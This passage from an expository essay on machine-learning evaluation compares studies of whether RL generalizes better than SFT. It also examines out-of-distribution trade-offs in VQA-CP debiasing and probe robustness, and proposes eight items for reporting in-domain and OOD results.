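| Card game, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
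| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved all four scores, while SFT lowered them. Chu and colleagues ran RL on a model that had already had some SFT, because they found that SFT was needed to stabilize the format of its answers. Their study therefore compares continuing with RL to continuing with SFT, and it doesn't show what RL does alone.

The claim soon became a premise for other work. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT* (2026), for example, proposes filtering the training data of vision-language models to close the gap between RL and SFT. Others questioned whether the gap was as general as claimed.

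### An early peak in supervised fine-tuning

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card game and navigation tests, added a mathematical task, and saved checkpoints throughout SFT. Like Chu and colleagues, they found that RL improved on the final SFT model. But in every case an earlier SFT checkpoint had a higher OOD score than the model after RL.

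In the card game, the Llama model learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its OOD accuracy kept rising until about checkpoint 140 and then declined, while in-domain accuracy continued to improve. In-domain loss, which is usually used to detect overfitting, also kept falling, so someone monitoring it would have had no reason to stop training.

Jin and colleagues then started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. RL restored lost OOD accuracy only when it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the in-domain games. They attribute this to RL needing a mixture of successes and failures to learn from. They also point out that many hands have several correct solutions. SFT penalizes a correct formula that differs from the example answer, while RL rewards any formula that works.

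To test the idea beyond these small tasks, they trained two Qwen models with SFT on worked mathematical solutions, then with RL on mathematics. The in-domain average covers six mathematics benchmarks, and the OOD average covers six others, including ones for science questions, instruction following and safety.

| Model and checkpoint | In-domain average | OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, best OOD checkpoint in SFT | 59.68 | 55.26 |
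| Qwen-2.5-7B, end of SFT | 62.47 | 51.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after RL | 62.87 | 54.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, best OOD checkpoint in SFT | 48.45 | 46.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, end of SFT | 51.04 | 41.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, after RL | 50.82 | 43.57 |

For the larger model, RL recovered about 85% of the OOD loss. For the smaller one it recovered 36%.

The best SFT checkpoint is an oracle choice, since it is selected using the OOD results. Its OOD average is the highest of several noisy scores, so it is probably a little too high. This matters for the 7B model, where that average is only 0.6 points above the score after RL.

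The two columns also use different scoring rules. The OOD scores are pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right in one attempt. The in-domain scores are pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, with k between 4 and 16 here. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts would score 20% on it by pass@1 but about 97% by pass@16. The 2.8-point in-domain gain therefore can't be compared with the 4.2-point OOD loss. The in-domain gain is also fragile, because four more solved problems on AIME24, a set of 30 competition questions, account for about 2.2 of the 2.8 points.

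The OOD average recovered during RL, but RL did not simply reverse the effect of SFT on each ability. The 7B model's instruction-following score fell from 61.37 to 52.13 during SFT and was still only 52.31 after RL. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 67.14 to 65.71 during SFT, then rose to 71.43 during RL, above its earlier peak.

### Fixed prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They also saw OOD accuracy rise briefly and then collapse, usually to near zero, but traced the collapse to the training prompts. The instructions in those prompts never changed, so a model could learn to ignore them.

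Fake environments were built to test whether the fine-tuned models still followed the rule in the prompt. The prompt gave a new rule, such as "1 means up", but the scoring program accepted only the old answers, so a model that followed the new rule should fail. In most cases the fine-tuned models did about as well as on the original task, which is strong evidence that they had stopped following the rule in the prompt and were still playing the original game competently.

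Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions during SFT. They replaced the words for the four directions in Sokoban with random words, whose meanings each prompt explained, and gave the face cards many different values. Accuracy on unseen instructions improved greatly, success in the fake environments collapsed, and accuracy on the original task changed little. When they also trained on written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat their RL baselines, including on harder puzzles.

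Varied prompts make the test less unfamiliar. A model that has seen the face cards take many values has already been trained on changes to the rule, even if it has never seen the particular values in the test. Fixed prompts also can't explain the whole difference between SFT and RL, since Chu and colleagues' RL models were trained on a single rule too and still improved on the new one. SFT seems more vulnerable to this flaw in the data, and varying the prompts removes much of the apparent memorization.

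### When a short run looks like a failure

Stopping fine-tuning early is not always the remedy, because OOD scores that fall at first can recover with more training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several base models on about 20,000 mathematical problems with long written-out reasoning and tested them on mathematics, code, science and general instructions. After one pass through the data, the models showed the weak transfer that earlier studies had reported. Over eight passes, several OOD scores fell, recovered and then exceeded those of the base model before fine-tuning.

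The table compares complete runs of Qwen3-14B-Base with the same number of training steps. The eight-pass run used larger batches, so it processed more examples in total.

| Benchmark | Base model | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics, in-domain) | 14.7% | 48.0% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.5% | 45.4% | 55.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1% | 46.8% | 63.3% |
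| IFEval (instructions) | 64.2% | 59.8% | 68.9% |

SFT appears to have harmed instruction following and barely helped science after one pass, but it improved both after eight. The larger batches don't explain all of the difference, because eight passes over only 2,500 problems with the small batches also beat one pass over 20,000 on all four benchmarks.

When models were trained for 16 passes over the data with a high learning rate that never decreased, OOD scores fell broadly late in training, and in-domain scores fell too. Weaker models gained less from the same data or got worse. Trained models also became less safe, because their reasoning was more likely to lead them to answer harmful requests.

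Ren and colleagues' dip and recovery looks like the opposite of Jin and colleagues' early peak. The difference is easy to understand in the card game, where the training rule contradicts the test rule and more practice with one can interfere with the other. Mathematical reasoning doesn't conflict with a science question in this way. But Jin and colleagues' Qwen experiment also used mathematical solutions and several of the same benchmarks, so task type can't fully explain the difference. The models also differ in generation and size, and Ren and colleagues found that capability matters.

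The two groups also use different baselines. Ren and colleagues compare the final model with the base model, while Jin and colleagues compare it with the best checkpoint during training. A model can finish with higher OOD accuracy than the base model but lower than its best checkpoint, so "SFT improves OOD accuracy" and "SFT forgets" can both be true of the same run.

### Giving both methods the same data

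RL and SFT also tend to use different amounts of data, even when the questions are the same. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured transfer to twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question did worse than RL. But RL generated eight answers to each question, so the researchers enlarged the SFT dataset in stages.

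SFT performed almost as well as RL when trained on the same number of correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number RL had produced, made SFT perform as well as RL. The incorrect answers may help because many contain sound intermediate steps. SFT did better than RL when 90% of its training answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model.

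That result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but it doesn't make RL unnecessary, since 90% of the data came from a model already trained with RL. The researchers also tried several mixtures and chose the one with the best benchmark scores, which slightly favours SFT.

Part of the measured transfer may reflect the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scores 9.2, the RL model scores 45.7, and the model trained by SFT on the larger model's answers scores 1.1. The questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would score around 10. A score of 1.1 therefore suggests that the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses. Jin and colleagues' versions of Qwen-2.5-7B score between 65 and 72 on the same benchmark. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL gains on the twelve-task average.

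### How much of the dispute comes from the checkpoint

Jin and colleagues' results allow a direct estimate of the effect of checkpoint choice, because the same runs can favor either RL or SFT depending on which SFT checkpoint is used in the comparison. The table shows the OOD average after RL minus the OOD average for SFT.

| SFT checkpoint used for comparison | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
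| End of training | +3.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Best OOD score | −0.6 points | −2.8 points |

The first row is closer to what a developer without OOD data would experience, since in-domain scores give no reason to stop at the earlier checkpoint. For that developer, RL brings a real gain. The second row is relevant to whether RL creates abilities that SFT never had. On this evidence, RL mostly does not raise the average above what SFT had already reached. But the row compares the best of many SFT checkpoints with a single model after RL. A fair test of the two methods' limits would also select the RL checkpoint with the best OOD score, while a fair test of practical use would not use OOD scores to select either checkpoint.

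The choice of checkpoint explains only part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues changed the result by varying the prompts, and Hou and colleagues by adding answers, so some of the effect that Chu and colleagues attributed to the training method is due to the data. A comparison between SFT and RL needs to use data that are as similar as possible and the same stopping rule for both. Even then, a single final score would not distinguish a model that never learned to generalize from one that learned and then forgot.

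## What must a report contain for the trade-off to be visible?

Even when a paper takes both scores from one model and applies the same stopping rule to every method, its averages can hide a trade-off. Test sets mix easy and hard examples, and a large gain on the easy ones can outweigh losses on the hard ones. Papers can also leave out the shifts and baselines that would make a method look worse.

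### Where the VQA-CP gains came from

The random-image penalty raised overall OOD accuracy on VQA-CP by 16.6 points at its highest weight, λ = 12. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* gives separate scores for yes/no, number and hard-to-guess "other" questions. The table shows the change from the ordinary model in percentage points. The shares of questions were calculated from the published scores.

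| Question type | Share of test questions | OOD, λ = 5 | OOD, λ = 12 | Held-out in-domain, λ = 5 | Held-out in-domain, λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 29% | +32.1 | +40.9 | −8.8 | −15.2 |
| Number | 15% | +12.1 | +29.4 | −6.5 | −15.2 |
| Other | 56% | +2.0 | +0.25 | −2.3 | −5.2 |
| All | 100% | +12.3 | +16.6 | −5.5 | −10.5 |

"Other" questions make up more than half of the test set, but at λ = 12 they account for less than 1% of the overall gain. Someone who tunes for the overall score would still choose λ = 12 over λ = 5. On the "other" questions, that choice loses most of the 2-point OOD gain and another 2.9 points in-domain.

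Teney, Kafle and colleagues therefore recommend analysing only the "other" questions. Researchers may also train on these questions alone, which roughly halves training time. The table shows part of the trade-off curve they obtained this way for the random-image penalty.

| Penalty weight λ | Held-out in-domain accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model) | 59.14% | 45.96% |
| 2 | 57.52% | 47.85% |
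| 4 | 56.89% | 47.95% |
| 8 | 54.93% | 47.01% |
| 12 | 53.27% | 46.20% |

OOD accuracy peaks at λ = 4, but at λ = 2 it is within 0.1 points of the peak and in-domain accuracy is 0.6 points higher, so λ = 2 is the better choice for most users. At λ = 8 and 12, both accuracies are lower than at λ = 4, so these settings are worse for any mixture of the two distributions. Readers could not make these comparisons if a paper reported only one row.

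Some methods did better on these questions. Unshuffling gained 4.7 points over its own baseline out of distribution and lost 0.8 in-domain, while gradient supervision gained about 1.4 points in both settings. The overall score barely reflects these gains because the differences between methods come mostly from yes/no and number questions.

### Equal averages, different difficulty

Averages can also hide how a model performs on harder problems. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a separate AI model to sort competition mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty. They then used reinforcement learning to train five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on one level.

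Averaged over all five levels, the copies scored between 78.6% and 80.1%. On the hardest level, the copy trained on the easiest problems scored 52%, no better than the original model, and the copy trained on the hardest problems scored 64%.

However, these tests used the training problems, so the 64% comes from problems the copy had already practised. The other four copies scored between 52% and 57%. In a second experiment with a separate test set, averages ranged from 79.0% to 81.5% and scores on the hardest level from 47.5% to 55%. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that each level had 40 problems and that the range on the hardest level amounts to three problems. Chen and colleagues also chose each checkpoint by its accuracy on this test set. The study shows that similar averages can hide different results, but it gives a poor estimate of how large those differences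 would be on new problems.

### What a review of probes found

A breakdown by question type or difficulty still describes only one test set. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) examines how widely researchers test probes that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The review covers 13 papers, from 2024 onwards, that tested such probes out of distribution.

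No two of the 13 papers used the same combination of OOD datasets. Of these papers, 61% omitted a strong supervised baseline, which the review defines as a simple probe trained on one of the model's middle layers. An unsupervised baseline, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own words and needs no training, was missing from 46%. The review's text gives the share that tested only one type of shift as 54%, but its list of papers appears to mark six of the 13, or 46%.

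In seven of the thirteen papers, the proposed method beat every baseline on average out of distribution. None of those seven included both a strong supervised baseline and an unsupervised one. The only paper that included both did not report that its method beat every baseline. Thirteen papers are too few to prove a connection between the missing baselines and these results, but weak baselines would produce this pattern.

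Stacey and colleagues then trained more than 2,000 probes under common conditions, each with 1,800 training examples. They measured how well each method ranked answers from most to least reliable. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means chance, and a negative score means worse than chance. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three datasets with short answers.

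| Method | Trained on the test dataset's own training data | Trained on nine other datasets | Trained on one other dataset, same task | Trained on three datasets, different task | Trained on one dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on the final layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
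| Answer probability, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

HUQ-SATMD combines a probe with the model's answer probability. When trained on nine other datasets, it scores 0.59, the highest in its column, and a paper that tested only this mild shift could call it robust. When trained on one other dataset for the same task, it does worse than chance. Across both language models in the study, the 0.59 is also the only case in which an existing method with a probe beat the untrained baseline out of distribution on short answers. The researchers' own method, which relies more on answer probability as examples become less like the training data, scored 0.61 in the same setting but only matched the baseline under the larger shifts.

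On long answers, almost every method scored close to chance out of distribution, but this result depends partly on how the researchers judged correctness. On one long-answer dataset, the middle-layer probe scored 0.04 and 0.19 under two shifts. When an AI judge replaced the automatic measure of correctness in both training and testing, the probe scored 0.31 and 0.46. Papers therefore need to name the measure of correctness as well as the dataset.

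The shifts in this comparison don't form a clean scale. A change of task usually also changes the subject matter, the length of the answers and the difficulty, so a low score doesn't show which change caused it.

### Variation between seeds

The main results in the probe study come from one random seed. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of them with five seeds on one dataset. For the final-layer probe trained on a different task, the original seed gave −0.33, while the average over five seeds was −0.02. Using that average would raise the −0.14 in the table to about −0.04, from worse than chance to roughly chance.

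The standard deviation over the five seeds was 0.18 on this shift and 0.03 in-domain, so error bars from in-domain tests would have understated the spread of the OOD score by a factor of about six.

Averaging over datasets reduces the variation between seeds, but it doesn't replace running more of them. For the middle-layer probe on the same type of shift, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.10 on one dataset to 0.05 on an average of three, but the original seed's average was still 0.30, compared with a five-seed average of 0.22. The general decline under larger shifts held across seeds, so the study's main conclusion doesn't depend on the seed it used, though small differences between methods might.

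### Eight items for a sound report

The evidence supports eight items. Some require only a few more lines in the paper, while others require many more training runs.

1. Both scores should come from the same model, because a retrained copy can hide most of the in-domain loss. This takes one additional test and no additional training.

2. The in-domain score should come from examples held out from that model's own training data. For VQA-CP, these would be the 8,000 examples that Teney, Kafle and colleagues propose. The model then has slightly less training data. Researchers should also publish the list of held-out examples so that other groups can use the same ones.

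3. The report should show the whole trade-off curve, including the setting at which the method does nothing. A single point can't show whether a weaker setting would keep most of the gain. The curve also helps to establish that the method caused the improvement, since the effect of a penalty should change with its weight. Researchers who tuned the setting have already trained these models and only need to test them and print the scores.

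4. Readers need the selection rule, the data behind it and the number of candidates, because choosing a model on OOD data can produce much of its apparent robustness. Disclosure takes a few sentences. For example, Stacey and colleagues used one dataset to choose between two versions of their own method, then gave the results with and without that dataset. Under the mildest shift, the score was 0.61 with it and 0.59 without it.

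5. Results should appear separately for each question type, difficulty level or other relevant subgroup. This requires no training, but someone may have to label the examples. Small groups also give noisy scores. With 40 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points.

6. The method should face several shifts of different strength. In another of their experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five groups that were progressively less similar. Its advantage over the original model shrank from 7.25 points on the nearest group to 1.25 on the fourth, and on the farthest it was 2.5 points worse. Each group had only 80 problems, so the last figure is a difference of about two problems. The steady decline across all five groups is stronger evidence. Adding shifts can be expensive if each one needs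 new data or new models.

7. Baselines should get as much tuning as the new method, and they should include a simple one. Otherwise the comparison partly measures how much effort went into each. A fair search can double the number of training runs in a paper that compares one new method with one baseline.

8. Scores should include the average and spread over several seeds, at least when the differences are small. Five seeds require five times as many training runs as one. This is often the most expensive item for large models.

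### How the verdict can change

The table applies these items to two imaginary debiasing methods, P and Q. The figures are invented percentages, chosen so that each new row affects the comparison. From the fifth row onwards, P and Q each use the strongest setting that lowers in-domain accuracy by no more than one point. Choosing this setting requires no OOD data.

| Information added | Ordinary training | P | Q | What a reader would conclude |
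|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 48 | 60 | 56 | P is the best method |
| Retrained copy's accuracy on balanced data | 70 | 69 | 70 | P has almost no cost |
| The tested model's own held-out in-domain accuracy | 70 | 58 | 68 | P costs 12 points and Q costs 2 |
| Trade-off curve: OOD accuracy at the setting with 68% in-domain accuracy | – | 53 | 56 | Q is better at equal in-domain accuracy |
| OOD accuracy when the rule above chooses the setting | 48 | 51 | 55 | Most of P's gain depended on choosing the setting with OOD data |
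| OOD accuracy on hard-to-guess questions | 40 | 36 | 44 | P is worse than ordinary training on these |
| Accuracy under a second, stronger shift | 40 | 37 | 41 | Most of Q's gain is specific to the first shift |
| OOD accuracy on the first shift after equal tuning of the baseline | 53 | 51 | 55 | Q's lead falls from 7 points to 2 |
| The same, as the mean over five seeds (standard deviation) | 53 (2) | 51 (3) | 54 (3) | Q's remaining lead could be chance |

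With only the first three rows, the choice between P and Q depends on the data the model will be used on. P is 4 points better on shifted examples and 10 points worse on in-domain ones, so it makes fewer errors only if more than about 71% of the examples are shifted. The fourth row shows that Q is the better choice for anyone who wants to keep in-domain accuracy at 68%, because Q is then better on the shifted data too.

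In the last row, Q leads ordinary training by one point, but with five seeds each and these standard deviations, the uncertainty in that difference is about 1.6 points. More seeds might still establish a small advantage for Q. A reader who saw only the first two rows would have chosen P, which does worse than ordinary training in the last row.

### Objections to reporting this much

The most serious objection is the computing time required. The probe study took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that other groups will find it difficult to repeat in full. They offer a smaller version with three datasets and two OOD settings, though they expect even this to add to researchers' workload. The average difference between its scores and those of the full version varies with the setting and the length of the answers, but is at most 0.093. The smaller version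 can therefore reveal a collapse under a large shift, but it can't separate methods with similar scores.

A group with little computing power can still provide the first five items, which mostly require additional tests of models it has already trained. It can also limit extra seeds to the setting chosen for each method. For example, training two methods at ten settings each takes 20 runs with one seed. Adding four more seeds at each chosen setting brings the total to 28, while using five seeds at every setting would bring it to 100.

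New measurements make results harder to compare with older tables. Researchers can keep the old columns if they label them correctly, but earlier methods will have blanks in the new ones until somebody reruns them. The old comparisons were also less direct than they looked. On "other" questions, the baseline models that different VQA-CP methods built on had OOD accuracies from 31.09% to 45.96%, so a method's position in the table partly reflects the model it started from. To keep future results comparable, Stacey and colleagues recommend reusing the OOD test sets from previous work instead of creating new ones for each paper.

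A report with many scores may also fail to show conference reviewers and engineers which method is best, because each method may win on some of the scores. If one method's trade-off curve lies above another's throughout, the ranking is clear. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much of each kind of data the model will receive. Readers who are given only an average can't recover the separate scores they would need to calculate their own.

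In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out that a single score reflects value judgements as well as performance. Accuracy treats every error as equally serious, and averaging over people assumes that a benefit to one person can offset a harm to another. A report that gives only one number still relies on these judgements but makes them harder for readers to notice.

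Some users don't need in-domain accuracy. If a hospital has replaced all its scanners, a model's accuracy on images from the old ones has no direct effect on patients. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a learning method and evaluating a model for a particular application. The hospital is evaluating a model for its own application, so it can reasonably choose the one that does best on images from its new scanners. A paper that claims its method generalizes still needs to report the in-domain score, because a method can do well on one shift by reversing a pattern in the training data. The hospital also has reason to look at that score if its next scanner might resemble the old ones.

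### Existing reporting schemes

Researchers have proposed standard formats that cover some of this information. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) introduced GenBench evaluation cards, small charts that summarize all the generalization experiments in a paper. A card records which types of shift each experiment tests and when they occur in training or testing. In the example card, one experiment trains a model on one language and tests it on another. The experiment also compares several pretrained models, so it covers a shift between pretraining and later training as well. Researchers can create the card with a web tool and put it in a paper's appendix.

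The cards are most useful for the sixth item, because they show whether a paper tested one shift or several. They describe the kind of experiment but don't include the trade-off curve or the spread over seeds. A VQA-CP paper could describe its shift correctly on a card and still take its in-domain score from a retrained copy of the model.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) addresses the broader problem of failures of validity, reproducibility and generalizability in science that uses machine learning. Its checklist is a consensus of 19 researchers from fields including computer science, social science and biomedicine. Scientists can use it to design studies, referees to review them, and journals to enforce standards. Enforcement matters because several of the eight items can make a new method look worse, which gives researchers a reason to leave them out.

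Reporting was sparse before either scheme existed. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled papers from leading language and vision conferences between 2017 and 2021 and found 195 that evaluated machine learning models. Of these, 53 used test data from a different distribution, 31 reported statistical significance, and 26 gave error bars or any other measure of variation. Few broke down results by subgroup.

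The probe review found gaps in the shifts and baselines in papers from 2024 onwards, after both schemes had appeared, but it covers one small field. Neither survey counts how many researchers use the cards or the checklist, so the surveys can't show whether the schemes have changed anything. The surveys also don't record whether a paper's in-domain and OOD scores came from the same model.
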